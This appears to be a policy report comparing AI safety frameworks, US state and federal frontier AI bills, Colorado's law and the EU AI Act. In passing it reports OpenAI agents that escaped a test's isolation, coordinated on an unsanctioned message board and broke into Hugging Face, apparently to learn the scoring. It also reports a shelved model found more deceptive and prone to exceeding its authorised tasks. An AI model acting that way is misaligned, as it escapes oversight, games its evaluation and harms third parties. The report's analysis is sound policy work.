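The most informative review so far concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable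 enough. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

If the reviewers are right, the safety of these models depended more on their limitations than on the framework, and those limitations are shrinking. But the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions at its request.

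On 15 October, Anthropic announced closer access for six METR staff. It gave them company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still redact confidential information. In the next assessment, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers could not check its reasoning.

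### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company's own standards stopping a product. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

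OpenAI gave up a release in a highly competitive market, apparently without a law or regulator forcing it to, which sceptics of voluntary standards would not have predicted. It later said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

But the decision is weaker evidence for published frameworks than for internal standards in general. The thresholds in the April 2025 framework concern what a model can do, while this model's reported problem was how it behaved. OpenAI also had an unusual reason for caution, because in July its agents had escaped from a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems, an incident that Barkett and colleagues also discuss. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is unclear whether the company would hold back a model for a year while competitors moved ahead.

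### Revision without a ratchet

Little in these frameworks makes them easier to tighten than to loosen. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them, whether they tighten or loosen the policy. The company must publish each new version and explain what changed, which makes loosening somewhat more embarrassing. It also says it will try not to lower its published safety goals merely because it missed them. The Montreal Protocol's first members, by contrast, needed a two-thirds vote to cancel the cut they had scheduled.

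There is some sign of an informal ratchet, in which companies keep the safeguards they have already built. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept its ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining or improving them. It mainly weakened its commitments to safeguards it had not yet worked out how to provide. Similarly, the egg producers banned starving hens to induce moulting only after they found an affordable substitute. A standard that follows this pattern will improve as safety becomes cheaper, but it won't make a company stop when safety is expensive.

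The frameworks have had more influence outside the companies, since legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on them when writing laws. The joint promises have also become more specific. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the Trump administration's term for all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*).

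On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The 2023 commitments required neither. Karnofsky's 2024 timeline placed outside audits after the first frameworks, so this step is roughly on schedule. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so until then the auditors may have little to check a company against except the framework it wrote for itself.

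## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the federal bills

Since January 2026, California has required large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. New York has passed a similar law, and Illinois has passed one that adds compulsory outside audits. These laws are the closest test so far of whether weak AI rules tighten, and the states took less than a year to add a significant new duty. Whether they can keep tightening the rules depends on Congress, where members have proposed bills that would override all three laws.

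### California's second attempt

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon it helped to make.

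Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom was making a version of the forestalling argument, but against a strict bill.

State legislators then became less ambitious. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that their next bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote one of these bills, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to the largest models, so the lighter duties probably mattered more to Newsom than the coverage did.

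New York's law became weaker before it took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul might have insisted on a weaker law anyway, but SB 53 gave her a ready-made text, which anchored New York's law to a lower standard.

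Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws in most respects, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The state senate passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, anintent (2026) reported, citing NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
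|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California's SB 53 | As in California's SB 53 |
| Safety framework | Write and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | No ban |
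| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 2025, audits from 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

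Illinois restored the yearly audit from SB 1047, with a start date two years later. No state has restored the ban on releasing dangerous models or the fines that grow with the cost of the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $50 million for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while the laws that passed allow $1 million.

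The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). A company can therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less, much as American websites could reduce their legal risk by promising less about privacy. The state laws limit this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, but the company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

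John Bailey defended transparency as the right place to start in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Illinois gives that view some support, because its legislators took California's transparency law, SB 53, and added audits with only five votes against. But they weren't acting on the results of SB 53, which had been in force for less than five months when the Illinois house voted in May.

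The three laws also reach well beyond their own states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Companies release the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Toymakers similarly responded to state chemical laws by reformulating their products everywhere.

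### The Hugging Face break-in and the first enforcement

Of the three laws, only SB 53 has taken effect, so there is little enforcement to judge. The year's best-known AI incident suggests that SB 53 may have a gap.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

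California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 sets no minimum for safeguards, so to decide whether OpenAI's were adequate, a court would have to find a minimum in the company's own framework or in other law.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts even if it causes no harm. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside both categories. Such a narrow definition will also leave later legislators with less evidence.

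### How a federal law could stop the states

If Congress had made SB 53 the national standard in September 2025 and forbidden states to demand more, Illinois could not have added audits eight months later. Supporters of audits would have needed a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. This kind of preemption is the main way a weak AI law could lock in, because reformers who might have won in one of the fifty states would have to go through Congress, where they seldom win.

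Congress had already considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would have set no federal rules in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws, and they differed a good deal in how hard those rules would have been to tighten.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which could have included the states' frontier AI laws (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more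 harm than good because it overrode state laws too broadly.

The three-year limit was a safeguard because the states would have regained their powers when it ran out unless Congress acted. The industry would have needed a new law to prevent that, and reformers would only have had to block it. The expiring fees in the US chemicals law had the opposite effect because the regulator needed them renewed. Three years is still a long time in AI, since no AI company had published a safety framework three years before the draft appeared.

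### The first FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's main safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covered only outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. It left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and how people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reported that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, now supported the bill.

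The new clause was narrower, but it had no end date, and it covered the subjects on which the states had acted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill's wording was less clear. It forbade states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so a court might have had to decide whether an existing law counted as new.

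In return, the bill asked more of companies than any state does. It divided them into tiers:

- Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months.

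The verifiers would have judged whether a company's safeguards were adequate, whereas the Illinois auditors will check only whether it keeps its promises. Safeguards would have been adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a test that leaves a lot of room for judgement. The Secretary of Commerce could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods.

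*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have had a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. That official could have tightened the rules without another vote in Congress, but a less demanding successor could have relaxed them just as easily. Another provision in the bill could only have loosened the law.

The same official could have raised, but not lowered, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide which companies the law covers. Algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so a fixed computing threshold can miss more dangerous models over time. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and better methods cut that to a tenth, an equally dangerous model would take 2 × 10²⁵, which is below the law's threshold of 10²⁶. The official could not have lowered the threshold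 to cover it, and the states could not have covered it with their own disclosure rules.

The timing left another gap, because the preemption clause had no delayed start but companies would have had up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and longer to hire a verifier. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the bill's preemption of state laws and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

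The bill posed the same dilemma as the failed federal compromise on egg-laying hens. Reformers who expected states to pass stronger laws soon should have opposed it, but those who thought state laws would not get much stronger had good reason to accept it.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have required outside evaluations, but evaluators could have certified themselves, and the government would have set no standards for them. The Commerce Department could have stopped a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

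The draft would have overridden the same three state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With the states also excluded, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. The July bill at least let an official update some of its requirements.

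Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the July bill by including good provisions on company security and by addressing models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

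Other industries had also asked Congress to override stricter state laws, but Anthropic had supported state AI laws. Its draft suggests that even a company that favours regulation may prefer a single rule that is hard to change.

### The bills of December 2026

By early December, the leading proposals no longer included preemption. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

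| Proposal | Who checks the models | How the government could stop one | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden, along with state powers to suspend a model |
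| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models | Allowed |
| MONITOR, December | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Allowed |
| SAFE AI, December draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Allowed |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three December bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration had already created something close to a licensing system through supposedly voluntary reviews, so MONITOR would put an existing practice into law.

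SAFE goes furthest. It would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and his co-authors think the government could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028. State laws would matter a great deal until then, which is another reason for the bill not to override them.

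### Why the proposals became stricter

This sequence runs from a transparency law to audits and then to proposals for licensing. Advocates of starting with weak standards might see it as evidence that weak laws lead to stricter ones, but several other things changed at the same time.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened after Illinois legislators finished with their bill on 27 May and after the June draft in Congress, so it cannot explain either. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity, and officials who had dismissed the risks began to take them seriously. The announcement may also have helped the Illinois bill, though a model's hacking abilities do not explain why legislators there chose audits.

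The break-in probably affected what Congress did next. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later, a Democratic supporter of the FRONTIER Act wanted to add rules on containing models because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Jacobs also mentioned models that break out of tests and hack other companies when she announced SAFE. The containment rules are hard to explain without the break-in, although politicians may cite an incident to promote a bill they already wanted.

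Lawmakers copied much of the wording from earlier texts. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in a federal executive order in 2023, then in SB 1047, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The June draft left out the words about a single incident and did not count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident. The July bill included both, which brought it closer to the state laws. But it differed from them in one important way, by counting any loss of control over a model as an incident, where the states require actual harm.

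The early state laws shaped the definitions in later bills much more than the duties. The strictest parts of the December bills, such as government evaluators and limits on the growth of capabilities, have no counterpart in the three state laws. But an inherited definition can weaken a strict law, since a licensing system that starts at 10²⁶ operations does not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

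Company support made the Illinois law easier to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it while trade groups objected, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Both companies already had frameworks and would have to follow SB 53 anyway, so their main extra cost was the audit. This fits the argument that companies that already meet a standard can come to support it. The argument explains less about SAFE, which would give the government far more control over what companies build.

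Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Large majorities also wanted a privacy law in 2000, but Congress never passed one. Voters may care more now that AI has become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but one poll cannot show that.

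There is little sign so far that the state laws or the companies' frameworks have made federal legislators feel the problem is solved. Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. Both politicians treated earlier self-regulation as a reason to pass a law. However, members who felt reassured would have had less reason to speak up, so these statements do not rule out that the state laws and frameworks made other members less inclined to legislate.

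None of the federal bills has passed, and proposals are much easier to tighten than laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the version without preemption, though Trahan says they are still talking.

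Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. In 2016, Democrats accepted broader preemption of state laws to get a stronger chemicals law through a Republican Congress. They may face a similar choice over AI. The terms to look for would be an end date for preemption, a delay in preemption until the federal rules are working, and an agency with the power to tighten those rules.

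## Two broad AI laws adopted early: Colorado and the European Union

The strict AI bills in Congress are only proposals, but Colorado and the European Union each passed a demanding AI law in 2024. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which cover the frontier companies, and began enforcing them in August 2026.

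### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

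The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed certain steps. Developers had to give their customers the information they needed to assess a system. Businesses that used a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and review it every year. They also had to tell people when the system helped make a decision about them, and let them correct their data and appeal to a human where technically feasible. Either kind of company had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general if it discovered discrimination.

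The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a system could discriminate even if nobody intended it to. Legislators removed the original duties for general-purpose models and passed the rest 28 days after the bill was introduced.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations" because he feared it would stifle innovation (TSS Colorado, *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). He urged legislators to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect" (The Hill). The act was due to take effect in February 2026, and Consumer Reports, which had backed the bill as a baseline, wanted legislators to use the time to strengthen it. A week after the signing, business groups told Polis that legislators had not addressed most of their concerns (AFSA, *SB24-205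 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024).

### The 2026 replacement

Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In August 2025 they delayed its start to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time. The AI company xAI then challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later, senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

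The new law applies from January 2027. The table compares its main duties with those of the 2024 act, based on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and the Assembly's summary of the 2024 act.

| Duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed |
| Run a risk management programme, assess impacts and review systems yearly | Removed |
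| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Give business customers technical documentation | Kept |
| Tell people that a system is involved | Kept |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct their data | Kept |
| Offer human review of a decision that goes against someone | Kept |

Legislators removed the duties that required companies to look for discrimination in advance, and the surviving duties mostly help individuals after a decision. A rejected job applicant will be able to learn that software influenced the decision. But finding out whether the software rejects women more often than men takes data on many applicants, and the new law doesn't require anyone to analyze that data.

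Enforcement is also more lenient. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, though, and the new act voids contracts that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). The xAI lawsuit could still delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

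### How late standards delayed the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and phased in its duties over three years. It set broad requirements for high-risk systems, covering data, documentation, human oversight and reliability, and left the details to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law.

The European Commission ordered these standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point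 for enforcement (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a bill amending several laws at once. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the high-risk rules only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or on a final date if they were not ready by then. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature".

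Tying the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards would have given companies a reason to work slowly, because they help write the standards. Parliament and the national governments instead set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the governments on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

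The table gives the main dates before and after European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people when they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
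| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

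Legislators were less lenient than the Commission in other ways. The Commission wanted to free companies from having to promote AI skills among their staff or register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept weaker versions of both requirements. They also added the ban on sexual images and gave the Commission's AI Office the power to inspect the premises of some AI companies. But they took machinery out of the act's direct scope, and the Commission will write separate safety rules for it by August 2028.

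The delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify most high-risk systems for the grandfathering clause already in the 2024 act. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market in November 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption will probably matter less than the one for old chemicals in the United States, because companies redesign software more often than chemicals.

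### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments added one during the negotiations. It requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose.

A code of practice fills in the details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies.

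This code was also late. It appeared ten weeks after the act's deadline of 2 May 2025, but the duties still began on 2 August. So late guidance did not always delay the duties, though in this case companies had another year before the Commission could enforce them.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

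The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face happened weeks before these powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to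 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

These are early steps, and the office may be too small to go much further. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

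### Why both governments retreated

Supporters of the changes cited the cost of compliance. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, which is less than €1 per EU resident. That seems too little to explain the retreat, although the estimate leaves out products that companies might have delayed or kept out of Europe. In Colorado, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

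Some of the definitions were also hard to apply. The EU had to clarify that a component added for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component just because it is inside a regulated product. Colorado replaced the category of "high-risk" systems with technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision. But unclear wording does not fully explain Colorado's changes, because the state also dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which it could have kept while clarifying the definition.

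Lobbying probably mattered in both places. Industry groups had asked Polis to veto the 2024 bill. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay four months later. By then it had a better reason to delay, because the standards bodies had missed their second deadline.

Pressure from Washington only partly explains why the EU and Colorado changed their laws. The Trump administration has criticised European technology rules, but the EU barely changed its rules for general-purpose models, even though American companies make most of the leading ones. It gave the most relief on high-risk systems, which many European manufacturers sell. Colorado postponed its law months before President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. That order and the xAI lawsuit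 better explain why legislators finished the replacement in two weeks after failing for two years.

The EU delayed its rules on familiar uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, rather than its rules for general-purpose models, which have changed fastest. This suggests that the main problem was not that both governments wrote rules before they understood the technology.

The number and experience of the companies affected fit the pattern better. The high-risk rules apply to businesses across the economy, many of which had never assessed an AI system, while the safety duties for general-purpose models fall on a few large developers, most of which already had safety frameworks. This supports Karnofsky's view that lawmakers will more readily require what companies already do. The safety duties also fit his suggestion of a broad statute with the details set elsewhere, but so did the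 high-risk rules, and the missing details became the reason for delaying them.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. If so, the same pressure will return as December 2027 approaches, especially if most of the standards are still missing.

### Would a weaker first version have lasted better?

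If Colorado had passed a law like SB 26-189 in 2024, the law would probably have met less resistance, and people could have been using their rights to an explanation and human review by early 2026. Instead, they have to wait until 2027, and the extra duties in the 2024 act never protected anyone.

The strict act may still have helped to produce the weaker one. Its approaching start date gave opponents a reason to accept a compromise. If Colorado had had no law, they could have blocked a new bill. Votes against fell from 22 to 6 in the House and from 7 to 1 in the Senate between the two acts. However, the court order had made the old act less of a threat by the time legislators voted, and some supporters of strict rules may have voted for the replacement because they feared ending up with nothing.

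The case for starting strict is stronger in the EU. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first but the option of adding them later. If they had prevailed, the Commission would have needed a new law to get the powers it gained in August 2026, at a time when it was trying to cut regulation. Because the act had set that date two years earlier, opponents would have had to pass a law to stop the powers from taking effect.

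The act also lets the Commission update some of the rules without new legislation. For example, unless Parliament or the national governments object, it can change the computing threshold above which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. The omnibus removed another way to tighten the rules, the Commission's power to make the code of practice binding on companies that refuse to sign.

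The EU's high-risk rules are harder to judge because they remain far stricter than Colorado's new law, but most companies do not have to meet them yet. A modest disclosure law that started on time would have helped people more in 2026. The stricter rules will make up for the delay only if the EU keeps to its new dates.

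## When a weak standard now is better than waiting

Colorado and the EU both retreated from strict first laws, so advocates who hold out for strict terms and win them may still lose them later. Weak first standards have varied widely in how soon they were tightened. The members of the Montreal Protocol tightened it within three years, while Congress didn't change the core of the US chemicals law for forty years.

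### The eight cases compared

The table covers the five older cases and the three AI cases. The two chemical regimes have separate rows, as do Colorado and the EU.

| Regime | How it began | What happened next | Time taken | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US egg producers' standard, 2002 | Voluntary, small increase in cage space | Cage space froze at the planned level, and states banned cages | 6 years to the first state law, 16 to a cage-free one | Ballot measures and pressure on retailers |
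| US chemicals law, 1976 | Binding, but exempted chemicals already in use | Congress tightened it | 40 years | State laws that made the industry want a national one |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | Voluntary, with no outside checks | Independent certification | About 16 years | Partly research on members' pollution |
| European carmakers' promise, 1998 | Fairly demanding target, no penalties | Binding law, which the EU is now loosening | 11 years | A missed target and a regulator ready to propose a law |
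| US online privacy, late 1990s | Self-regulation | State laws, but no general federal one | 18 years from the FTC's request to California's law | The threat of a ballot measure |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Binding, halved the main chemicals | Complete phase-out | 3 years to the first tightening, 5 to the second | Scheduled reviews, new science and substitutes |
| AI companies' frameworks, 2023 | Voluntary, from ambitious to vague | More reporting, weaker promises to pause | About two and a half years | Competition |
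| State frontier AI laws, 2025 | Binding, but companies write their own frameworks | Illinois added yearly audits | 9 months | States' freedom to go further |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Strict | Repealed before it took effect | 2 years | Business opposition and a court order |
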